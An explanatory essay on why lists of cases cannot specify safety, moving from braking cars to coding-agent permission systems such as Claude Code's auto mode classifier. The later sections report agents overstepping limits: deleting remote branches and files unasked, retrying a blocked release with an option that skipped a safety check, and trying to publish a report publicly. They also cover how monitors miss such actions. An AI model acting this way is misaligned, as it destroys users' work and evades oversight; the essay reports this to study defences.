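# Specifying safe behaviour for agents with infinite behaviour spaces, and why lists of safe and unsafe cases fail

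## Why a list of cases cannot define safety in an infinite behaviour space

An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a driverless car, a warehouse robot, or a program that writes and runs commands on a computer. Whoever builds one has to say which behaviour counts as safe. A list of permitted and forbidden cases is enough for a vending machine, but an agent that reads continuous sensors or writes free text can behave in more ways than anyone could write down, and most of what it does will match no entry.

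The *state* is everything about the agent and its surroundings that affects what happens next. For a car driving towards a stopped lorry, that is roughly the car's speed and its distance from the lorry. A *sensor reading* is the agent's measurement of part of the state, and it can be wrong. For example, the car's radar may read 52 metres when the true distance is 50. An *action* is what the agent does at one moment, such as braking. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one complete run, and the *behaviour space* is the set of all trajectories the agent could produce. A *specification* classifies every trajectory in that space as acceptable or unacceptable. *Enumeration* tries to do this by listing individual cases.

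The idea of a specification as a set of runs comes from computer science. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) models a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states (a run that ends repeats its last state forever) and defines a property as a set of such sequences. A program has the property if every run it can produce belongs to the set. A specification in this sense has to cover whole runs, including those nobody has observed.

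A safety property rules out some "bad thing". Formally, a property is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite opening stretch after which no continuation can satisfy the property; Alpern and Schneider call the bad thing "irremediable". "The car never touches the lorry" is a safety property because contact violates it and nothing afterwards can undo that. "The car eventually arrives" is not, because a car that has yet to arrive may still do so. Alpern and Schneider call this second sort a liveness property, and they proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. Roşu's *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* counts as a safety property the rule that every process, once started, must stop before 10 units of time have passed, since the rule is violated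 at a definite moment, when the time runs out.

The definition also applies to agents that learn. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) applies it to the set of all trajectories a trained agent may follow, and describes safe learning as ensuring that the agent selects only trajectories that satisfy the property. The definition is also useful in practice because, as Roşu points out, a program that watches the run can detect any violation after a finite time. For a car, though, detecting a collision at the moment of contact is too late to be useful.

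### One inequality for a braking car

Suppose the car travels at speed v, that t seconds pass before its brakes take hold, and that it then slows at a constant rate a. During the reaction time it covers vt. Braking takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). The car can therefore stop short of the lorry if its distance d satisfies

d > vt + v²/(2a).

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the right-hand side is 10 + 40 = 50 metres. The same formula gives an answer for every other combination of speed and distance. There are uncountably many such combinations, so even an infinite numbered list would leave some out.

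Road engineers use this sum routinely, and the Texas Department of Transportation builds its design tables on it. Its *Stopping Sight Distance* assumes a human driver who takes 2.5 seconds to react and slows at 11.2 feet (3.4 metres) per second squared. At 45 miles per hour, almost exactly the speed in the example, that driver needs 359.8 feet (about 110 metres) to stop. This is more than double the distance in the example because the values of t and a are different, so anyone who relies on the formula has to justify those values as well as the algebra.

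If the car is 30 metres from the lorry and still travelling at 20 metres per second, it can no longer avoid a collision (assuming that it has no room to swerve). It will travel 10 metres before its brakes take hold, and in the remaining 20 it can only slow to about 14 metres per second, or roughly 50 km/h. The *failure set* is the set of states in which the harm has already happened, which here means the states with the car touching the lorry. The car is in a *doomed state*, which lies outside the failure set but from which no available action can prevent failure. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, also uses the word "doomed" for a vehicle heading for a wall 2 metres away at 100 km/h.

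Roboticists have several names for this distinction. *Inevitable collision states* introduced the concept under that name, and *A Short Paper about Motion Safety* (Fraichard, 2007) showed how easily a robot's designers can miss it. In Fraichard's example, a robot moves along a line towards a fixed object. Every position short of the object is free of collision, so a planner that checks only positions will accept one just in front of it, and a robot that reaches that position at speed will crash whatever it does next. If the object is itself approaching at speed w, the braking part of the distance grows from v²/(2a) to (v + w)²/(2a), because the robot has to stop and then reverse until it matches the object's speed. With the car's numbers and an object approaching at 10 metres per second, the braking distance grows from 40 metres to 90.

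A rule against entering the failure set is thus too weak if a controller checks it only one step at a time. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) explains that the rule "might eventually become infeasible", because the controller can obey it at every step until it reaches a state where it no longer can. The designer wants the set of states from which the agent can avoid failure for all time. The paper calls this set the viability kernel and identifies it as the largest safe set. For the car on a straight road, the braking inequality describes this set.

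Papers differ in what they call a failure state. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025) notes that definitions often include every state from which catastrophe is inevitable, whereas *Safety with Agency* (2025), which deals with race cars, reserves the term for states that have "already failed", such as a car off the track or in contact with another. The narrow definition is more helpful because it separates crashes, which are easy to describe, from the states that make them inevitable, which outside simple cases are hard to work out from the physics. LaValle observes that the region of inevitable collision shrinks to the obstacle itself at a standstill and grows with the square of speed. He adds that a robot moving in two dimensions may be able to swerve, while a small aircraft may be bound to crash from the moment it enters a winding cave, or even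 earlier, if it can no longer avoid the entrance. Planning programs of the kind LaValle describes do not compute the region because it is too complicated.

One way around the difficulty is to use a smaller set that is easier to check. A *shield*, called a "safety filter" in most robotics papers, is a component that removes or replaces actions that could lead to failure. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) describes a version in which the designer supplies a backup policy, a fixed procedure for avoiding failure. The filter accepts a proposed action only if it leads to a state from which the backup would work, and otherwise switches control to the backup. For the car, the backup is full braking, which succeeds if the car stops safely. A state from which the car could be saved only by swerving therefore counts as unrecoverable. This gives the car somewhat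 less freedom but requires much less computation.

### Finitely many points cover nothing

Suppose an engineer lists safe states instead of using the inequality: 20 metres per second at 61 metres, 20 metres per second at 62 metres, and so on for a million entries. Each entry is a point in the plane whose axes are speed and distance. A point has no area, so even a million of them cover none of the plane's area. If the car's speed and distance vary continuously, the probability that they ever exactly match a listed pair is zero.

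An *allow list* permits only what it names, so a car with an allow list of exact states would almost never have permission to move. If the car instead had a *deny list* of exact states, which permits everything except what it names, it would almost never have to brake. Choosing the entries more carefully or adding more exact states would not change either result.

### Rounding makes the list finite and still far too long

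A natural objection is that real sensors have finite precision. A 12-bit sensor returns one of 4,096 values, so a robot with such sensors has finitely many possible readings, and somebody could in principle label each one.

Five 12-bit sensors have 2⁶⁰ possible joint readings, about 1.15 × 10¹⁸. A computer checking a billion of them every second would need about 36 years. Describing a behaviour takes more than one reading, because a single reading can't show whether an obstacle is approaching or receding. Ten readings in a row give 2⁶⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 181 digits. The same growth makes it hard to search for failures. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* notes that the space of possible disturbances to a system grows exponentially with the length of the trajectory.

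The number of possible actions multiplies in the same way. Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020), in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, simulated a small humanoid robot that had to learn to walk. They varied only six of the robot's 20 joints, gave each of those six three possible positions, and limited each action to at most four steps of about an eighth of a second. That still leaves (3⁶)⁴ = 282,429,536,481 possible actions for half a second of movement. In 24 hours, a brute-force search found 89 that moved the robot without making it fall.

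Coarser rounding shortens the list but can make the agent perform worse. With two positions per joint instead of three, Rong and colleagues had under 17 million actions to search, but the best walking the robot learned covered about 4.3 centimetres per action, compared with 6.8 on the finer grid. They also point out that nobody knows in advance how fine the rounding needs to be. They say a driver can take a gentle bend with coarse time steps, but drifting round a sharp corner requires turning the wheel at precise moments to keep control of the car.

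A computer can fill in a very large table of cases when the state has only a few components. The table for aircraft collision avoidance has half a trillion cases, though no person wrote or read them one by one.

### Between the entries

Letting each entry also cover nearby states is more promising, but it still takes too many entries. If 20 metres per second at 80 metres is safe, presumably so is 20.1 at 79.8. If every component of the state is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and each entry covers a cube with sides of 0.1, covering the whole space takes ten entries along each axis, or 10ᵈ entries for a state with d components. That is a hundred entries for two components, a million for six, and 10²³ for the walking robot, whose state has 23 components (three for the position of its centre of mass and one for each joint). Halving the side of the cube multiplies the count by 2ᵈ.

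The car has only two components, so the hundred-entry list is easy to write, but it still mislabels some behaviours. Let speed run from 0 to 40 metres per second and distance from 0 to 200 metres, so that each cell spans 4 metres per second and 20 metres. In the cell that runs from 20 to 24 metres per second and from 40 to 60 metres, the car can stop at 20 metres per second and 58 metres but not at 23 metres per second and 42 metres. Both behaviours get the same label. If the engineer marks the cell safe, the list contains a *false negative*, an unsafe behaviour passed as safe. If the engineer marks it unsafe, the list contains a *false positive*, a safe behaviour blocked. The curve defined by the inequality passes through 18 of the 100 cells, and all of them have this defect. A grid ten times finer in both directions reduces the share to about 2 per cent, but that is still nearly 190 of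 its 10,000 cells.

One safe case can prove that nearby cases are safe if there is a known limit on how quickly safety changes between them. *Safety with Agency* defines its failure set with a margin function, which is negative in failed states, and requires the function to be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that there is a limit on how fast it can change from one state to the next. If that limit is L and a state has a positive margin m, no state closer than m/L has failed. This inference requires a formula for the margin and a proven value for L. An engineer who has both already has a description of the failure set and doesn't need the list of cases.

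Without such a bound, success on the listed cases is weak evidence about the rest. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) write that even if nobody has tuned a car to pass the listed test scenarios, the arguments that it will cope with similar ones are "weak at best". Fraichard examined the collision-avoidance methods of several museum guide robots and an automated wheelchair, all of which had worked in crowds without noticeable collisions. He found that each method ignored something it needed for safety, such as the fact that people move. He conjectures that the people had been avoiding the robots, and suggests that the record might have been different among blind visitors.

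### The same action in a different context

The entries so far have been states, but many real lists name actions instead, such as "never delete this file" or "never exceed that speed". These lists are much shorter, but no single label fits an action that is safe in some states and unsafe in others. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 50 metres to stop. Holding that speed for one second is safe when the car is 80 metres from the lorry, because it leaves 60 metres. When the car is 55 metres away, the same action leaves 35 metres, and the car can no longer stop in time.

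Safety engineers define unsafe actions by their context. The *STPA Handbook*, a manual for a widely used method of hazard analysis, defines an unsafe control action as one that leads to a hazard "in a particular context and worst-case environment". Its running example is an aircraft's automatic brake. The aircraft needs to brake on the landing roll, but braking during a normal take-off may send it off the end of the runway. The handbook adds that if an action were always unsafe, the engineers would never have included it in the design. So nearly all the actions that matter for safety are right on some occasions and wrong on others.

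A list that only forbids actions also fails to cover hazards caused by omission, because an agent cannot violate it by doing nothing. On the landing roll, for example, the hazard is that the brake command does not come, comes too late, or ends too soon.

Adding contexts to the list makes it grow quickly. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* tabulates five conditions for the command that opens a train's doors: whether the train is moving, whether there is an emergency, whether the train is aligned with the platform, whether something obstructs the door, and whether the door is already open. With only two values for each condition, this one command needs 32 rows. Every further condition at least doubles the table, and conditions such as speed can take more than two values. The context can also include past events. In one of Roşu's examples, the use of a resource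 is acceptable only if the user authenticated at some earlier point.

Designers usually have less work to do if they specify which states are bad and let a program find the actions that lead to them. *Safe and Robust Robot Behavior Planning via Constraint Programming* (2023) calls this approach a large improvement over its predecessor, which required the designer to identify the dangerous combinations of state and action by hand. In the paper's example, a robot moves on a grid of 25 cells whose outer cells are unsafe. The designer names the unsafe cells, and the planner rejects any move that could end in one.

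Defining a rule's context with a formula removes the gaps between listed cases, but engineers can still draw the boundary in the wrong place. In slides on the crash of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw in September 1993, Thomas (2018) describes software with two numerical conditions for recognising a landing: a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear strut, and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The aircraft came down in a crosswind, one side first, on a runway so wet that its wheels skimmed over the water. The conditions were not met, so for several seconds the software blocked the systems that would have slowed the aircraft. Two people died. The software had worked as designed, and Airbus afterwards lowered the load threshold to 2 tons.

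### When a list is the right tool

Lists can still work where the options are few, discrete and independent of context. In an example from Roşu, a client receives a one-time key, and the policy is to activate it, use it at most once, then close it. Exactly five sequences comply, counting unfinished ones: nothing at all; activate; activate, close; activate, use; activate, use, close. Anyone can check this list by eye. Roşu then relaxes the policy to allow repeated use before closing, and the number of acceptable sequences becomes infinite, although the policy is no harder to state.

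Even when a list is adequate, its author must decide what happens to everything it leaves out. Marcus Ranum's essay *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* argues strongly against allowing whatever is unlisted. Ranum recalls that in the early days of networks there were 15 well-known ways to break in, and an administrator could consider and block each one. By the time he wrote, a typical antivirus package recognised more than 75,000 viruses, while he had about 30 legitimate programs installed, so listing the programs was plainly less work. He describes persuading a client to protect a banking website in the same way. The system diverted any request that did not match a complete list of correctly formed addresses, and he reports that the site held up well.

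A deny list produces false negatives because it misses every danger that nobody thought of in time, and these errors become much more common when the agent is an optimiser that searches for whatever a ban has left open. An allow list produces false positives because it blocks everything new until someone approves it. Ranum's clients objected that they could not possibly know every program their companies relied on. He dismissed the objection, and he was probably right for installed software, where the good cases are few enough to count. But the car's safe states are as uncountable as its unsafe ones, and a useful assistant that writes free text has no short list of acceptable sentences. For agents like these, switching from a deny list to an allow list only replaces false negatives with false positives.

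### What can take the place of a list

Engineers use three main replacements for a list of cases. A *region* is a set of states or sensor readings, usually infinite, described by a finite formula such as the braking inequality. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) presents safe sets in this form, as all the states where some function is at least zero. An *abstraction* maps many concrete states to one abstract state, which reduces infinitely many cases to a finite number that a complete table can cover. A *classifier* is a learned or prompted model that labels a behaviour, or a representation of it, as safe or unsafe. Engineers usually use one when nobody knows how to write the formula.

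No notation with finite expressions can express every specification. Roşu proved that there are as many safety properties as there are real numbers, but such a notation has only as many expressions as there are whole numbers. Most safety properties therefore have no finite description, whether as a formula, a table or the stored weights of a neural network. This limit rarely matters in practice, because a requirement that a person can state is already a finite description. The harder problem is turning that requirement into something a machine can check when it uses words like "harmful" or "reasonable" rather than "distance" or "speed".

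## Coding agents: from lists of permitted commands to a classifier

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits a software project's files and runs programs by writing commands to the *shell*, the part of an operating system that carries out typed instructions. Two numbers described the state of the braking car, and one inequality separated safe states from unsafe ones. A shell command is a string of text with no fixed length, and nobody has an inequality that separates safe commands from unsafe ones. The 95 printable characters on a standard keyboard make about 3.6 × 10³⁹ strings of 20 characters. Most of those are gibberish, but there is still no limit to the number of working commands, because a command can chain any number of programs together or start a script that the agent has just written.

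People who write lists for coding agents therefore use patterns, such as "any command that begins with this program's name". One pattern covers infinitely many commands, but it misses other programs that do the same job. *One Goal, Many Commands* (2026) examined 1,709 deny lists, with 13,332 rules in total, and searched for commands that would still carry out an operation the list's writer wanted to block. More than 44 per cent of the lists missed at least one such command, in both little-known and popular projects. Completing a list aimed at specific operations would take 217 more commands on average. List writers left out some commands because they ignored less familiar ones, and left out others on purpose because people also need them for harmless work.

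Allow lists have failed too. *CVE-2025-54131 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, describes a flaw in the code editor Cursor. Before version 1.3 fixed it, an attacker could get commands outside the user's allow list to run without approval. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, warns users that a deny rule matches the text of a command and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

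### One command, two effects

Even a complete list of commands would leave open which ones are safe, because the text of a command does not determine its effect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile a program. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. The `make` program looks up the meaning of "clean" in a file in the project, so the same command might delete a folder that the compiler can regenerate in one project, but delete the source code and the project's entire recorded history in another.

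Wu and colleagues built 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asks the agent to run secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a harmless twin with the same request and command. A language model that judged commands from the full conversation blocked 61.8 per cent of the harmless twins. Asking the model to predict each command's effects did not lower that figure. The researchers then ran each command in a closed container that they could restore, and gave the model a short report of what had changed. With this report, the model blocked 1.0 per cent of the harmless twins and stopped the harmful command in 84.3 per cent of the dangerous tasks. The method works only for effects that the container can undo. Restoring the container cannot recall a password sent over the network, so the researchers disabled network access.

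### Asking the user every time

Claude Code originally left these judgments to the user. By default, it asked for approval before every file write and shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users who wanted fewer interruptions could write an allow list of command patterns or turn on a *sandbox*, which *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) describes as isolating shell commands from the network and most of the file system. A sandbox limits the damage a command can do regardless of its text, but Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that each new capability needs configuring and that any task requiring network access breaks the isolation. The only other option was to switch off all the prompts.

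The prompts produced *approval fatigue*, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93 per cent of prompts, and later reported 97 per cent in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Most commands are routine, so a high approval rate is weak evidence of inattention on its own, but other studies also found signs of it. Of the 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read such prompts carefully, and 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to make them go away. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience, although the typical change they reviewed did not get smaller. The approval rate for human-written code fell in the same projects over the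 same period.

Even users who read each prompt carefully see only the command and have to work out its effect themselves. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a project's setup script. The prompt looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

Fatigue also leads users to write allow rules that are too broad. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands. It also found that 5 per cent allowed every command and another 43 per cent had a rule for an interpreter such as Python. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, so allowing one to run with any input is close to allowing everything. Even a short list with such a rule therefore permits an unbounded set of behaviours.

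Many of the rules that people want cannot go on such a list. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, collected 481 public files in which developers give Claude Code standing instructions in ordinary English, and checked which of their security rules matched a built-in control. Only about 4 to 16 per cent did, depending on how closely the control had to fit. A command pattern can enforce "never run `npm publish`" (the command that releases a software package to the public), but not "run `npm publish` only when cutting a release", because the text of the command is the same whether or not it is permitted. It also cannot enforce "never commit secrets", which depends on what the files contain.

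### Auto mode's three tiers

In March 2026 Anthropic introduced *auto mode*, in which a second language model handles most approvals. Auto mode has since become the default in new versions of Claude Code. According to Anthropic, the original design sorted each action into one of three tiers.

A fixed allow list covers tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading files and searching text. An allow list suits these tools because there are few of them and they leave the project unchanged in every context. The user's own allow rules also apply at this stage.

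Edits to files inside the project folder also go ahead without review. A programmer can inspect and reverse a harmful edit with version control, the software that records changes to a project. Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, makes an exception for certain protected files, including Claude Code's own settings.

Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

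A user's old allow rules could have let commands bypass the classifier. For example, a rule permitting every Python command would have exempted some of the commands most capable of causing damage. Auto mode therefore suspends rules that grant blanket shell access, free use of an interpreter or the run commands of package managers. Claude Code uses another list to recognise these broad rules, and Anthropic concedes that this list is a best effort based on real-world usage and that "any list will inevitably be incomplete". Narrow rules, such as one that permits a project's test command, remain in force, although Anthropic warns that they can still let through an unanticipated destructive argument. To have such commands checked, users can turn on a setting that sends nearly every shell command to the classifier, but this adds a delay each time.

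### How the classifier reaches a decision

At launch, the classifier received the user's messages and the agent's *tool calls*, the exact commands and requests the agent wanted to carry out. Anthropic removed the agent's own explanations because an agent could mislead the classifier by claiming, for example, that the user had already agreed. It also removed the output of tools, where an attacker can plant instructions for the model to follow (*prompt injection*). When Anthropic restored both, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions. Given only tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

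The classifier works in two stages. A fast stage answers yes or no with a single token (a word or part of a word), under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If it flags the action, a slower stage reads the same material and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the fast stage, so only a minority need the extra computation of the slower one.

Both stages use the same written instructions, which tell the classifier to judge an action's real-world impact and not just its text. If the agent writes a program to a file and then runs the file, the classifier should evaluate the program. If the agent chains several commands, the classifier should treat them as one action.

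The classifier then checks the action against more than twenty default block rules, which Anthropic sorts into four groups: destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, crossing trust boundaries, and bypassing review or affecting other people. A short list of exceptions allows harmless actions that technically match a rule, such as installing software the project already lists as a requirement. By default, only the project itself counts as trusted, but users can add servers and services their organisation controls.

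Finally, the classifier checks whether the user authorised the action, using deliberately strict rules. An action is not authorised just because it serves the user's goal, so anything the agent chooses on its own initiative lacks permission until the user grants it. For example, the classifier treats "Can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission to start fixing.

The classifier can follow the instruction about real-world impact only as far as its inputs allow. If the agent runs a script that was already in the project, the classifier receives the script's name but not the contents the agent read. When Wu and colleagues ran auto mode on their tasks with hidden harm, 62.7 per cent ended in damage. Replacing its classifier with their own approver, which received a report of the observed effects, cut this to 6.9 per cent. They used other companies' models for both the agent and the classifier,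 so the figures do not measure the product as Anthropic ships it. However, Anthropic's own models would have been missing the same information.

Anthropic has since widened those inputs. It says that Claude Code now checks for unsaved work before a command that might discard it, and gives the classifier the result. Claude Code also checks whether an upload's destination is public or private, because, according to Anthropic, sending the same code can be routine when the destination is private and a leak when it is public.

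### "Clean up old branches"

In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A *branch* is a separate line of work on a software project. Local branches are on the programmer's own machine, while remote branches are on a server that colleagues usually share. The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match some of their names, and issued a command to delete every branch that matched.

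In auto mode, the deletion counts as neither a read-only action nor an edit inside the project folder, since the branches are on a server. A rule allowing all shell commands would have let it through, but auto mode suspends such rules, so the command goes to the classifier along with the user's request. The fast stage, which leans towards blocking, should flag a bulk deletion on a server.

The slower stage then has to establish what the command would do. It would delete an unknown number of branches that may contain other people's work. This fits the block rules on irreversible loss and on shared resources that the agent did not create, and none of the default exceptions that Anthropic describes covers it. The only remaining ground for allowing the command is the user's intent, but the user never mentioned the server. Anthropic says auto mode would block the command because the request was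 vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user might have meant only the local branches.

The user would have authorised the same command by naming the remote branches and asking the agent to delete them. Under the current rules in *Permission modes*, a user must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. Saying "You can force-push" (overwrite the shared history of a branch) is not enough unless the user also says which branch. Whether an action is safe therefore depends partly on what the user has said, just as it depended on the distance to the lorry in the car example.

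### Lists of categories

The block rules and exceptions are still a deny list and an allow list, but their entries are categories described in English, and the classifier decides what falls under each one. Anthropic advises users who add entries to write them as they would describe their systems to a new engineer. Unlike a list of exact commands, an entry such as "production deploys" can cover commands its author has never seen, but nobody can work out in advance exactly which commands it covers.

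Anthropic ranks these categories by precedence. Hard rules, such as the ban on sending confidential data outside, block an action whatever the user has said. Exceptions can override the softer rules, and so can a user who describes the exact action.

The categories keep changing. By November 2026, *Permission modes* described about 45 kinds of action that the classifier blocks by default. The current rules normally allow changes sent directly to a project's main branch, which the original rules blocked. A list of categories grows more slowly than a list of commands, but someone still has to notice what is missing and decide where each category ends.

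Deny rules remain useful because Claude Code applies them before it consults the classifier. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that engineers at the driverless-vehicle company Nuro use them to forbid the most dangerous commands. A manager at Garner Health said that curating lists of approved commands by hand had been tedious. Most of his colleagues now use auto mode in every session.

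### What the first tests measured

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions and reported the errors after each stage.

| Actions tested | Error | After the fast stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | False positives | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | False negatives | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside | False negatives | 1.8% | 5.7% |

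The slower stage reviews only what the fast stage has flagged, so it can release an action but never add a block. This reduces false positives but increases false negatives. On real traffic, it cut the number of actions that auto mode wrongly blocked from about 85 in every thousand to 4. Among the overeager actions, it more than doubled the share that got through.

The 17 per cent figure is 9 misses in 52 cases. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 9 to 30 per cent (Wilson's method). Narrowing it to about three percentage points either side would take roughly 600 cases. Anthropic says such cases are scarce because Claude has to attempt something dangerous in a real session and somebody has to record it.

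The interval also leaves out two sources of error. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the set contains no dangerous action that everybody overlooked. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the fast stage and choose the classifier's inputs, which may make the results look better than they would on new cases. The test on synthetic leaks is much larger, and the same formula gives a range of about 4 to 7 per cent. But that range applies to leak attempts that Anthropic generated, many of them deliberately disguised, and is weak evidence about an agent that oversteps while trying to help.

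### Mistaking a request for consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger, such as a deletion or overwritten history, but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change awaiting review), and the agent overwrites the branch's history. The request is related to the action but does not authorise it. In other cases, the classifier treated one earlier approval of a similar action as standing permission. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the instructions, but found no version that did more good than harm.

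An independent test suggests that better judgment alone would not solve the problem. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting branches, from a benchmark that deliberately leaves the limits of each request unclear. An answer key defined which items the agent could change. Claude Code's classifier blocked 11 of the 24 actions that went beyond those limits (46 per cent) and 19 of the 52 that stayed within them (37 per cent), a difference too small to show that it could tell them apart. The checkers in OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code blocked 7 and 20 per cent of the forbidden actions, respectively.

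Across the three products, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments. The answer key allowed the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the request did not include this limit. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the limits to each request and submitted the same actions again. Claude Code's misses fell from 67 to 8 per cent, and its false positives from 42 to 2 per cent. When the agents repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs.

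These results probably overstate the benefit in ordinary use, because the researchers took the added sentences from the answer key, and real users will state their limits less completely. The high miss rates don't describe everyday work either, because the benchmark consists of unclear requests. But the comparison shows that the classifiers needed a fuller specification of the user's limits. A classifier can't enforce limits that nobody has given it, and a stronger checking model did not reduce the misses for Codex or Qwen Code.

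*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tests whether agents respect unstated limits on harmless tasks. Writing the limits into the request would reduce the test to matching text. In the paper's opening example, three of four agents deleted an old settings file when asked to tidy up.

A classifier can still fail in two ways when its limits are stated. First, it may lack the facts it needs to apply them, such as who owns the job that the agent wants to cancel. Yang and colleagues tested a classifier modelled on Qwen Code's and found that, with explicit limits but no tool output, it still allowed 60 per cent of forbidden job cancellations. Adding the output cut this to 4 per cent. Removing tool output is meant to protect against prompt injection, but it can also withhold facts the classifier needs. Second, the classifier may recognise that an action lacks authorisation and allow it anyway. Codex did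 this with 16 of 30 actions that it rated as medium risk, usually on the grounds that the effects were small or reversible.

### The study of 1,053 testers

A classifier with these faults may still be safer than a tired human. In August 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, recruited by a research company, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the prompt did not run that command. The testers blocked the command in 143 sessions, or 13.6 per cent. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

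Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. It follows that both blocked 137 and neither blocked 110. The testers also became less careful during a session, blocking about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change with session length.

The gap is too large to be due to chance, but the experiment covers a narrow situation. The testers had no code or data of their own to lose in the artificial environment, and they may have been more careless than a programmer working on a live product. The commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the classifier is known to be weak at judging actions that would be fine if the user had agreed to them. Anthropic reported the 89 per cent figure without saying how many harmless commands auto mode would have blocked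 in the same sessions. The experiment also compared auto mode with people who were clicking through prompts. Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it advises against relying on it for high-stakes infrastructure.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. However, users had chosen their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. In a separate test, the company Trajectory Labs found no successful prompt injection attacks on Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence about the classifier, because only 0.09 per cent of attacks had succeeded against the same models without auto mode.

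The programmer Simon Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he pointed out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands would still have run, and asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He preferred to look for ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

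### After a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason, along with an instruction to find a safer approach and not bypass the restriction, and keeps working. Anthropic argues that this makes false positives tolerable, since a mistaken block usually leads to one more attempt instead of ending the session. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

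The limit on repeated blocks exists because an agent that meets an obstacle may try another route to the same result. In one of Anthropic's examples, a safety check stopped an agent from releasing new software, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. In another, which Anthropic described in August, an upload of a report to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

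## Bans added one at a time: the Eurisko program and the nearest unblocked strategy

When a coding agent is blocked and tries another route, it does on a small scale what a program called Eurisko did in war-game tournaments. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, wrote Eurisko to discover useful ideas by experiment. In July 1981 it won a tournament with a fleet that exploited gaps in the rules. The organisers closed those gaps, but Eurisko found new ones and won again in 1982.

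The game was Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player designs a fleet of futuristic warships on a budget of a trillion credits. More than a hundred pages of rules set the costs and trade-offs. For instance, heavier armour makes a ship less agile. Lenat, in *EURISKO*, estimates that each ship has about 50 parameters with roughly ten values each, which gives about 10⁵⁰ designs for a single ship, and a fleet can have up to 100 ships. The game's designers had analysed it with a mathematical model and concluded that the best fleet was about 20 enormous ships.

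Lenat started Eurisko with a fleet of that kind. The program varied the number, size and weapons of the ships, threw out illegal designs, and simulated battles between the rest. It then turned the differences between winners and losers into rules of thumb for the next round of designs. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports some 10,000 simulated battles. Lenat checked the results about every 12 hours and deleted rules he thought were bad. He gives himself 60 per cent of the credit for the win and the program 40 per cent, but says the program came up with all the innovative designs.

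Eurisko's 1981 fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small missile weapons. A typical opponent had about 20 ships, each with one huge gun. In the first exchange of fire, Eurisko usually lost about 15 ships and the opponent about 5, but after five exchanges the opponent had none left.

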